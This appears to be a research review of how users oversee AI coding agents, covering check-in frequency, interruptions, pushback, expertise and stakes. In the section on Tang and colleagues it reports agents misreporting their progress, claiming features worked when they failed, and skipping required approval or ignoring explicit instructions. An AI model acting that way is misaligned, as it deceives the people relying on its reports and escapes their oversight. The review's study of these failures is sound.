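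Users who rarely interrupt an agent could also be supervising it at other times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which researchers identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Interruptions mainly reflect live monitoring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced programmers plan before the agent implements anything and check everything it produces. A programmer who works this way might use auto-approve and rarely interrupt, and would look inattentive in Anthropic's data.

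Some experienced users also want the agent itself to stop at certain points. *Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey had no beginners for comparison, so it can't show whether these preferences came with experience.

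## Do people who know the task better want fewer check-ins?

Tool experience is how long or how often someone has used an agent. Domain expertise is how well they understand the task, and they can have little of it even after hundreds of sessions with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding* report describes a senior engineer asking their first question about Rust, a programming language, as a beginner at that task. It describes an accountant who has never used Python as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and can catch the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

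People who know the task better could want fewer check-ins or more. An accountant, for example, can put the rules in the request, which leaves the agent less to ask about. But an accountant can also spot errors that a beginner would miss, and so gains more from seeing unfinished work.

### Experts get more work out of each prompt

The report covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the user framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around.

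In a typical novice session, each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, it set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. But experts may also bring different work. When Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Four steps separate a novice from an expert, so the adjusted gap between them is roughly

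1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41 for actions and 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63 for output.

Novices got five actions from a prompt and experts got 12, but an expert doing comparable work would get about seven. That expert would also get about 980 words of output, compared with the novice's 600. Most of the raw gap therefore reflects what people were doing, when they did it and which model they used, rather than how well they knew the task.

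The analysis does not control for experience with the tool. Someone who has learned over hundreds of sessions how to write a good prompt will give more precise directions, and Claude could mistake that skill for knowledge of the task.

### Good instructions leave less to ask

Suppose two developers report the rounding fault in the online shop. One writes only that the payment test fails. The agent reads the error, finds two possible rounding rules and stops after five actions to ask which one the company uses. The other developer writes that the company rounds tax once, on the invoice total, and tells the agent to run the payment and refund tests afterwards. The agent finishes after 12 actions without needing to ask anything.

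The second developer got more than twice as much work from one prompt, but they may be just as willing to answer questions as the first, since they answered this one before the agent could ask it. The first developer's turn was short because the agent chose to stop, so it doesn't show that they wanted more check-ins either. The number of actions per prompt, like turn length, also leaves out any permission prompts the user answered along the way.

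Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). In the payment task, the developer chooses the rounding rule and the agent chooses which lines to edit.

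This suggests that users would mind being asked about the rounding rule less than being asked which file to open first. But the split only shows who made each decision, so it can't tell us whether the agent asked. The user may have set the rule in the first message, answered a question about it, or overruled the agent later.

The split also shows that long chains of actions can come from opposite habits. Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. So one user may get a long chain by leaving the plan to Claude, and another by specifying the plan so fully that Claude can carry it out without help. An expert's 12 actions could come from either habit, and the average split for all users doesn't show which, though a split by level of expertise could.

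### The rating and the results come from the same transcript

Experts also succeeded more often. Novice sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Novice sessions reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for the others. These rates are adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate.

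A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

The link between expertise and success has a weakness, because Claude inferred both from the same conversation. When a developer tells the agent to run the refund tests, the request raises the expertise rating even if the developer knows nothing about refunds, since asking for verification is one of the signs of expertise. The request also adds at least one action to the turn, and if the tests pass, they count as hard evidence that the session succeeded.

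Corrections may cause a similar problem. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of expert sessions and 4% of novice sessions still ended in verified success. A user who corrects Claude looks more expert, but pushback also counts as evidence that the session is in trouble. Some expert sessions may have been counted as troubled because a careful user objected to something that was easy to fix. If so, experts would seem better at rescuing sessions than they are.

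Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatically recorded data and against a stronger model, which agreed with them on most sessions. These checks make random mislabelling less likely, but a second model given the same sentence about refund tests would probably give the same rating. A short test of the user's knowledge before the session would avoid this problem, because the session could not affect the rating.

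Even if the link is sound, novices may not need more check-ins. A question about the rounding rule helps only if the user knows the rule or can find it out. Otherwise, an agent that explains the options and recommends one may be more useful than an agent that stops and waits.

### Professionals hand over one or two steps at a time

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* seems to point the other way. Between August and October 2025, its researchers watched 13 developers work with their usual agents for 45 minutes each, interviewed them, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience, and the survey respondents averaged 12.8 years. The 13 developers had their agents carry out a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once.

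However, the steps the researchers counted were instructions, such as items on a to-do list, and one step can take several actions. To carry out "Fix the rounding function", an agent might need a dozen actions to search for the function, read it, edit it and run the tests. A developer who hands over one or two steps at a time could therefore also be one of Anthropic's experts, with 12 actions per prompt.

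Nine of the 13 observed developers were working in their own field, and they carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working in unfamiliar fields, set requirements and let the agent lead the implementation. They didn't always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the running program, and two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install. The last developer, also in an unfamiliar field, wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

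In this group, the people who knew the task better read more of the agent's code, but they didn't clearly hand over less. The figures for each developer give a median of 1.5 steps per prompt on familiar tasks and 2.0 on unfamiliar ones, but means of 2.2 and 2.0. Thirteen people are too few to conclude much from, and the paper is inconsistent about one of the nine, whom it elsewhere counts as working outside their field. Still, the difference in how they checked makes sense, because people who know what the code should look like can find mistakes by reading a change, while anyone can see whether a button works.

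The survey answers suggest that experienced developers want to stay involved in decisions and in work that needs domain knowledge. Twenty-eight respondents described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two described them as unsuitable. For business logic and other work that needs domain knowledge, two found agents suitable and 15 did not. Twelve said agents could not replace human expertise or decision-making, and no one said they could. This fits how people use Claude Code, where users make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution decisions to the agent.

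No respondent described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work. One wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering." The researchers had recruited people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, so the respondents were probably enthusiasts, which makes their reluctance more striking. But the questions were open-ended and asked which tasks suited agents, not how often an agent should stop. Developers willing to leave an agent alone for an hour may not have thought to mention it. The study also had no beginners for comparison.

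Delegating work in small pieces may have worked better with the agents of the time. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 19 developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers who delegated a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it up. The main obstacle was the agent's lack of knowledge about the project, and developers who supplied that knowledge did better. So experts might delegate small pieces because the agent needs their guidance, and might delegate larger ones if it didn't.

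### Experienced developers accept more of the agent's code

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor on a much larger scale. The data covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary by Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. If a less experienced developer accepted 50 changes out of 100, the more experienced one would accept about 53. The difference remained after Sarkar accounted for role, sector and seniority.

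With autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, less experienced people accepted more. This is the reverse of the pattern with agents, so experienced developers aren't simply more willing to accept whatever an AI tool offers. One explanation is that an agent's output depends more on the request, and experienced developers make better requests. They were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send planning messages before asking for code, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates overall.

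The two accounts of the study differ on whether experienced developers ask the agent to explain code more often. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that they were 0.8 points less likely to do so, while LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) lists interpretation among the things they asked for more often. Both report that experienced developers asked for planning more often.

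Acceptance is a poor measure of trust, because people can accept code without reading it. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, users committed 59.4% of the code that agents produced, and 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had done better work in those sessions or the users had looked less closely. In Sarkar's data, designers accepted agent code 14% more often than engineers did, though they were probably no better at judging it.

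Sarkar also found that companies merged 39% more code after the agent became Cursor's default, with no significant change in how often they reverted it over the next six months. This counts against the idea that developers were accepting a lot of obviously bad code. But Sarkar compared companies with and without access to Cursor, so the result can't show whether the extra code that experienced developers accepted was good.

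The studies of professionals, Claude Code and Cursor don't really conflict, because one developer could fit all of them. She plans the rounding change herself and tells the agent to carry out the first step. The agent takes 12 actions without asking a question, and she reads and accepts the result. She wants to control the plan and review the finished code, but doesn't need the agent to check in between the two.

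The studies also define knowledge differently. Anthropic's rating covers knowledge of a single task, while the other two studies rely mainly on years of work. A developer with 20 years of work would count as experienced in those two studies but might be rated a beginner in Anthropic's data when first using Rust.

### Working through an agent can weaken understanding

If knowing the code makes people better supervisors, it matters whether delegating leaves them knowing less. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who each built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that couldn't see the code and supplied only general snippets of up to five lines. Students with the chatbot therefore had to write or adapt the code themselves.

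Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. They then had 20 minutes to add features to the game, and this time everyone used the chatbot. Nobody had told them in advance about the questions or the second task.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, using about half as many prompts (5.8 on average, compared with 11.6). But they scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. In the second task they did little better than the chatbot group, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first websites were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

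In both groups, students who did well on a web programming quiz at the start understood their code better. But in the agent group, weaker students produced websites as accurate as those of stronger students, so you couldn't tell from the finished websites alone which students would be able to judge the agent's next change.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits more closely also tended to understand them better. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them by simply typing their next prompt. These groups could overlap, and the file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the opening quiz. The pattern held when Balepur and colleagues accounted for quiz scores, but they call the analysis exploratory because only 27 students used the agent. Even the file-by-file reviewers averaged less than the chatbot group, so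 asking people to approve each file may not give them the understanding they would get from writing it.

The students still preferred the agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, even those who had worked with the chatbot rated using an agent for new tasks 3.9, using the chatbot 2.7, and being able to switch between the two 4.1. They were aware of the effect on their understanding, since their own ratings of it rose and fell with their scores. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

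Agents can help students, and also programmers who have never used one. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), 20 experienced users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, tried an agent for the first time. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, they completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and successful users spent about half as much active time with the agent.

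The experiment with students compared delegating code with writing it, so it can't show whether check-ins would preserve a user's understanding, or how many it would take. Its agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. A stronger agent would need less help and might leave users understanding even less of the code, although it might also write code that is easier to follow. The students were also making a small game for course credit and would never have to maintain it. A developer who will be responsible for the shop's refunds next month has more reason to want to understand the code, and may be more willing to accept an agent that stops to explain it.

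## Who stops the work more often, the agent or the user, and why?

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code stops to ask users questions more often than they interrupt it. In the SWE-chat logs, users interrupt more often than the agent asks. If the SWE-chat finding is right, users may be stepping in because agents ask too little, but if Anthropic's is right, agents already ask quite a lot and some of their questions may be unwelcome.

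### Why agents ask and why users interrupt

Anthropic compared how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it in 500,000 interactive sessions, grouped by how complex the user's goal was. Both became more frequent as goals became more complex, but requests for clarification increased faster. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest.

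Anthropic's text doesn't include the rates. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells content-management software, reports that on the most complex goals the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. These figures fit Anthropic's description, and Cosmic may have taken them from Anthropic's chart, but they are second-hand.

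Anthropic also had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
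| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Clearer instructions could have prevented at most 48% of the agent's stops, those where it offered a choice between approaches or asked about a vague request. An agent that needs a password still has to ask for it, even when the instructions are clear.

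Interruptions are a poor measure of how many questions the agent failed to ask. In 14% of them, the user had enough help or wanted to take over. In another 32%, the user supplied context or a correction. A question might have helped in some of these cases, but in others the user was probably correcting an ordinary mistake. The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, so the reasons for the rest could change this conclusion.

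### SWE-chat finds few questions and a lot of pushback

The SWE-chat data come from 589 users of Entire, a logging tool that saves a record of each session alongside the project's code. Baumann and colleagues downloaded the records they found on GitHub. They measured stops only in the Claude Code sessions, about 69% of the total, so that they could compare their results with Anthropic's.

The sessions fell into three groups by how much of the committed code the agent had written: none, some, or more than 99%. In every group, users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asked for clarification (3.0% to 3.2%). Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts in each group.

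### Why do the two studies disagree?

Users interrupt more often than the agent asks questions in SWE-chat, while Anthropic's data shows the opposite. The difference comes from how often the agent asks. Claude Code asked in perhaps 16% of turns on Anthropic's most complex goals, but in 3% of turns in SWE-chat. Interruption rates don't explain the reversal, because users interrupt somewhat less in SWE-chat than in Anthropic's data, where the rate was between 5% and 9% depending on experience. That should make interruptions less likely to outnumber questions in SWE-chat.

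| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a question | Broad: includes requests for test results, passwords and approval | Apparently only calls to Claude Code's question tool |
| Users | All interactive Claude Code users | Open-source developers who publish their logs |
| Tasks | Separated by complexity | Pooled; explaining existing code is the most common specific request |
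| Dates | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |

The definition of a question probably matters most. An agent in Claude Code can call a tool that shows the user a question with options, or it can write the question in its last message and end the turn. Baumann and colleagues use the tool as their example of an agent stop, and their totals suggest they counted only calls to it. The dataset contains 8,601 calls to the tool and about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 calls per 100 prompts, which is close to the 3% they report.

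Suppose agents used the tool only to offer a choice between approaches, the reason for 35% of stops in Anthropic's table. Counting all the other stops as well would raise the rate to

3.1% / 0.35 ≈ 9%,

about twice the rate of interruptions. The real proportion may be quite different, but written questions would have to be rare for SWE-chat's 3% to be the full count.

Plan approvals could also reverse the order. The SWE-chat interruptions that came directly after the agent presented a plan, 14.7% of the total, work out at about 0.7% of turns. Agents presented 2,966 plans in total, or about 1.3 per 100 prompts. If presenting a plan counts as a stop by the agent, and turning it down doesn't count as an interruption, the rates become

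agent: 3.1% + 1.3% = 4.4%

user: 4.5% − 0.7% = 3.8%.

This is rough because it mixes figures for Claude Code with figures for all agents. Still, counting plans differently is enough to change whether the agent or the user stops the work more often.

Differences in tasks also explain part of the gap. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when users wanted them to create, restructure or connect code, and in 2.7% when users wanted explanations or tests. But these differences probably don't explain all of it. If Cosmic's 16.4% is right, and "more than twice" means between two and three times, Claude asked in 5.5% to 8.2% of turns even on Anthropic's simplest goals.

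The effect of the user population is harder to judge. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, while a typical session in Anthropic's *Agentic coding* report has about four turns, but a few very long sessions may have raised the SWE-chat average. In the most common type of SWE-chat session, the user gives precise technical instructions and corrections. These should leave the agent with less to ask, though the published figures don't show how much less.

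The dates are the weakest explanation. The two studies overlap in early 2026, and SWE-chat's rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

Baumann and colleagues suspect that agents ask too little. Testing this requires counting the questions in the agents' written messages, which other researchers could do by reading the last message of each turn in the public SWE-chat logs.

### How often do users really object?

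Pushback is about ten times as common as interruption in SWE-chat, but the 46% pushback rate depends on a broad definition and imperfect labels. The labelling model got 21 in 100 test cases wrong. If its errors all went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The errors probably partly cancel out, but the researchers told the model to favour the pushback label when it was unsure and the message contained words such as "wrong" or "broken".

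*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a paper on simulating the users of coding agents, defines pushback more narrowly, leaving out messages that add information the agent could not have had. Suppose the agent rounds the tax on each item, and the developer replies that the company rounds the total. Baumann and colleagues' definition covers this reply because it supplies missing context. Under the narrower definition, the reply wouldn't count as pushback if nothing in the request or the code had revealed the rule. But the agent could have prevented such a reply by asking a question, so the narrower definition is better for measuring the agent's mistakes and worse for finding questions it should have asked.

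Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate of objections in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The two studies aren't independent, because 5,785 of these sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from code editors with a built-in agent. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the user had asked for or meant, and the user visibly objected. A second pass discarded almost half of the episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

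Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, the kind SWE-chat also covers, while SWE-chat found 46 pushback messages per 100 prompts. One episode can include several objections, and Tang and colleagues preferred to leave out doubtful cases. Given the ninefold difference, the claim that "users push back on half of all turns" reflects the counting method as much as users' behavior.

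### What goes wrong before users step in?

The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the most common problem. It misread the user's intent in 27% and misreported its own progress in 23%, such as by saying that a feature worked when it still failed. An episode could fall into more than one category.

Asking the user a question would seldom have prevented the agent from breaking an instruction, because the user had already said what they wanted. Some users had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and it kept asking. Others had told it to get explicit approval before marking a task as done, and it didn't.

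Questions would help more when the request is underspecified. This was the case in 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent. For example, an agent interpreted a request for pagination as endless scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages. Underspecified instructions were a cause in 15% of all episodes and 11% of those in command-line sessions. These figures are less certain than the others, because the model couldn't determine a cause in 27% of episodes, and its labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

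The 11% gives a rough idea of how many objections a question might have prevented. Applied to the two measures of how often users object, it comes to

5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6 and 46 × 0.11 ≈ 5

per 100 turns. SWE-chat's agents asked in about 3 turns out of 100. If the higher estimate is right, they missed more useful questions than they asked. If the lower one is right, they missed few.

### Would users rather correct finished work?

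Users may not want a question even when it could have prevented a correction. A developer who requests a new checkout page might not know what they dislike until they see it. In SWE-chat, users pushed back after 74% of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps, tied for the highest rate among 20 topics. This could mean that people like to react to something they can see, or that agents are bad at layout.

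Correcting the agent afterwards also tends to be safe, at least in Tang and colleagues' data. About 90% of episodes took effort from the user and reduced their trust but did not damage the project, and only 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. A user who knows this might reasonably let the agent guess. But over half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

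When an agent guesses instead of asking, logs show how the user responds to the guess, but not whether the user would have preferred a question. They therefore can't settle how often users want agents to check in.

### What happens when an agent asks more?

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers each spent 25 minutes with Claude Code, which asked questions only occasionally, and 25 minutes on a different task with Aporia, an agent that asks a series of yes-or-no questions before it writes any code. Both agents ran on the same model. The programmers were extending a website for managing academic conferences, for example by restricting who could see the details of a submitted paper. Aporia might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. It keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests to check that the finished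 code follows them.

Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and three times as many decisions overall. When they later described from memory what their program did, 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the paper's PDF.

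Aporia's extra questions didn't significantly change how much effort or frustration participants reported. On average, they rated their effort slightly lower with Aporia and their frustration slightly higher, but with 14 people the study could easily have missed a modest difference. They rated the questions 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness. Nine said Aporia raised points they hadn't considered. Four found some of the questions irrelevant, and one of them complained at different moments that questions were "too obvious" and "too detailed". Another participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them.

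Many participants said they would choose an agent like Aporia when they were unsure what they wanted or the task was critical, and a conventional one for clear goals and small edits. This suggests that the same person can want many questions on one task and none on another, so an average rate of questions would be a poor guide to what users prefer.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being asked questions. Aporia also provided the tests and the list of decisions, and participants rated the list (4.4) even higher than the questions. The researchers chose tasks with many open decisions. Participants also stayed at the screen, so they never had to leave other work to answer a question, which is often what makes a stop disruptive.

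In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students also rated clarifying questions, but they compared two sets of questions about the same vague request. Their ratings can show which questions were better, but not whether the students would have preferred an immediate answer.

### What makes a question redundant?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, call a question redundant if the request already contains the answer, as when an agent asks for the exit code after a developer has written that the build fails with exit code 1. They call a question unanswerable if it is about something the user probably doesn't know, such as the order in which internal software components run.

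To see which questions help, they removed details from real bug reports and let a model question a simulated user, played by GPT-5, before a coding agent started work. These were the results:

| Questions from | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
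| Nobody, but with the full bug report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model matched GPT-5 with about two fewer questions per task. When the researchers left answerability out of its training, it still asked 2.5 questions, but the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than with no questions. Users who complain that an agent asks too many questions may therefore be objecting to what it asks, and might accept the same number of better questions. The experiment can't test that because its simulated users don't lose patience.

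*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter test, under which a question is also unnecessary if the answer wouldn't change what the program does. The method takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the programs for one answer reliably give a different result from those for the other. In the online shop, rounding each item gives 30.01 and rounding the total gives 30.00, so the agent should ask which rule to use, but not what to call the rounding function.

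Fang and colleagues then tested agents on programming tasks for which they had a list of the questions worth asking. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked far too few questions. Of those it asked, 59% were on the list, but they covered only 15% of it. An earlier method called ClarifyGPT, running on the smaller GPT-5-mini, covered 37% of the list, but only 14% of its questions were on it. With the new method, GPT-5.5 also covered 37% of the list, and half of its questions were on it. An agent may therefore miss much of what it needs to know whether it seldom asks or asks constantly.

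No users rated these questions, and developers care about more than what a program does. For example, two payment libraries might charge customers the same amount, but the developer will have to maintain whichever one the agent picks. Claude Code stops most often to offer a choice between approaches, and some of those choices would fail Fang and colleagues' test even though the developer would have wanted a say.

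## Do higher stakes make users want more check-ins?

When an agent guesses instead of asking, the stakes are how much harm a wrong guess would do and how hard it would be to undo. The online shop's developer can fix a badly named function in a minute, but a wrong command in the live customer database could make the shop lose its orders. Developers say they want check-ins for high-stakes actions like the database command, but this caution is harder to find in how much autonomy they grant agents and how closely they read permission prompts.

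### Developers want a stop before risky changes

The most detailed evidence is the survey by Wu and colleagues. In August and September 2026 they recruited users of coding agents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants could earn US$6 for a valid response. Only 124 of the 492 submissions from social media and referrals passed the screening, compared with 79 of 91 from Prolific. The researchers set the minimum completion time at 13 minutes because that was roughly the boundary between a fast group and a slow group of responses. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels, so the cut-off probably didn't create them.

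The 203 respondents who remained had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. Most lived in the United States. They don't represent developers in general, and the survey left out anyone who had tried agents and stopped using them.

When asked where an agent should pause, 65% of respondents chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. So high stakes are a common reason for wanting a check-in, but not much more common than ambiguous instructions.

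Developers mentioned stakes less often when explaining why they had stepped in themselves. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. This is compatible with wanting check-ins when stakes are high, because even a rare danger can justify a stop if the damage would be large.

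Developers also tended to want check-ins at the points where agents had gone wrong for them:

| Reason for stepping in | Check-in wanted | Among those who gave this reason | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| The agent changed more than requested | When the agent departs from the plan | 59% | 34% |
| The agent used too much time or money | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

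Wu and colleagues tested 70 pairs and found 14 significant links, none of which involved risky commands. Developers may want an agent to stop before dangerous changes as a precaution, whether or not they have ever had to prevent one.

### The agent's action can matter more than the task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files and send messages from the user's computer. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

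| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

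Students had the weakest wish to approve the agent's actions in the task with the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only told the student which file to submit, and the student could check before submitting. In the email task, the agent itself sent the email, which couldn't be undone. Even a student who had told the agent to send it thought the agent should have paused first.

The email differed from the other tasks in more than reversibility. It was the only one whose result another person would see, and the students rated the agent's work on it lowest. They had just watched the agent send a message without showing it to them, which may have made them keener to be asked for approval. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences mattered most. Still, the study shows that calling a task "high-stakes" isn't enough to predict whether people want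 a check-in.

People may also delegate a task but keep its last step for themselves. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Respondents were relatively willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate physical health, mental health and professional tasks. Communication would include the email that the students wanted to approve. These findings are consistent if people want the agent to write the message but want to decide whether to send it. Many respondents described a split of this kind in their own words.

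People's reluctance to hand over health tasks fits the idea that they prefer to do tasks themselves when mistakes would cause harm. However, Wheeler and colleagues found that people also wanted less automation when they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling. Someone might keep writing their own therapy journal because the writing itself helps, even if an agent would make no mistakes.

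### Why the type of work explains so little

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they grant agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of respondents answered 4 or 5, compared with 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. This order roughly fits the idea that people supervise more closely where mistakes are more serious. But the answers for each activity covered the whole scale. For example, 12% closely supervised the agent in testing, and 13% let it work independently on planning.

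Differences in how high developers rated activities overall accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between the activities' average ratings accounted for only 2.1%. Neither explains the remaining 70.3%, which includes measurement error and unusual patterns in individual developers' ratings, such as trusting an agent with planning but not with tests.

The 2.1% isn't a measure of how much stakes matter, because the same activity can have high or low stakes. Testing a hobby game is not like testing an insulin pump. Suppose two developers both give a rating of 2 whenever the stakes are high and 4 whenever they are low:

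| | Testing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| **If one has only risky work and the other has none** | | |
| Developer A, medical devices | 2 | 2 |
| Developer B, hobby games | 4 | 4 |
| **If each has some risky work** | | |
| Developer A, risky tests and harmless documentation | 2 | 4 |
| Developer B, harmless tests and risky documentation | 4 | 2 |

The model would attribute all the variation in the upper half of the table to differences between developers and leave all the variation in the lower half unexplained. Differences between activities would account for 0% of the variation in both halves, even though stakes determine every rating.

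The survey would also miss some effects of stakes because it asked for only one rating per activity. A developer who watches every payment test and ignores the rest might answer 3 for testing. Current products may also hide differences. Wu and colleagues note that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, so a developer can't easily vary autonomy by type of work.

The 2.1% figure suggests that a product shouldn't set its check-ins by activity alone. A rule such as "ask more during planning than during testing" would match developers' habits hardly better than a single setting for all activities.

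### Developers at Microsoft mostly keep the right to sign off

The survey of 448 Microsoft developers in *You Shall Not Pass!* includes measures that come closer to stakes. The paper was published in 2026, but its answers are older. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reports the same number of responses and the same exclusions for a survey sent out in July 2025, so the developers answered before the more reliable agents of that winter came out.

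Developers described where they wanted AI involved over the next one to three years. Three language models sorted the written answers by the most autonomy each developer would accept, and researchers who re-coded a sample agreed closely with the models' sorting. In 74% of answers, AI could at most produce work that took effect only after the developer approved it. In 10%, AI could go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and in 16% it could act with minimal human involvement. The researchers counted borderline answers at the lower level of autonomy, so the 74% may be a few points too high.

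The developers also rated how important each task was and how accountable they felt for its outcome. These ratings are not quite the same as stakes, but both should rise with the harm a mistake would cause. Neither significantly predicted whether a developer would give up the required sign-off. Developers were less likely to give it up on tasks they enjoyed and identified with, and more likely to give it up on demanding ones. But those who felt more accountable were less willing to let AI produce the work in the first place, rather than just make suggestions.

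So a developer may insist on approving harmless code because they like writing that kind of code, and hand over an important decision because they have too much to do. Personal differences were large here as well. The measured factors together explained 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted, and adding a separate baseline for each developer to the model raised this to 49%.

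The developers did mention stakes in their explanations. Many wanted to keep control of design and planning, and one warned that misalignment there "can derail entire projects". The odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were less than half as large for design and planning as for writing code. But the odds were higher for a category that combines testing, code review and security than for writing code. The researchers suggest that people worry less about this category because checking is already part of the work. The category may also be too broad, since in the survey by Wu and colleagues testing received the most autonomy and security nearly the least.

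### Many developers approve actions without a close look

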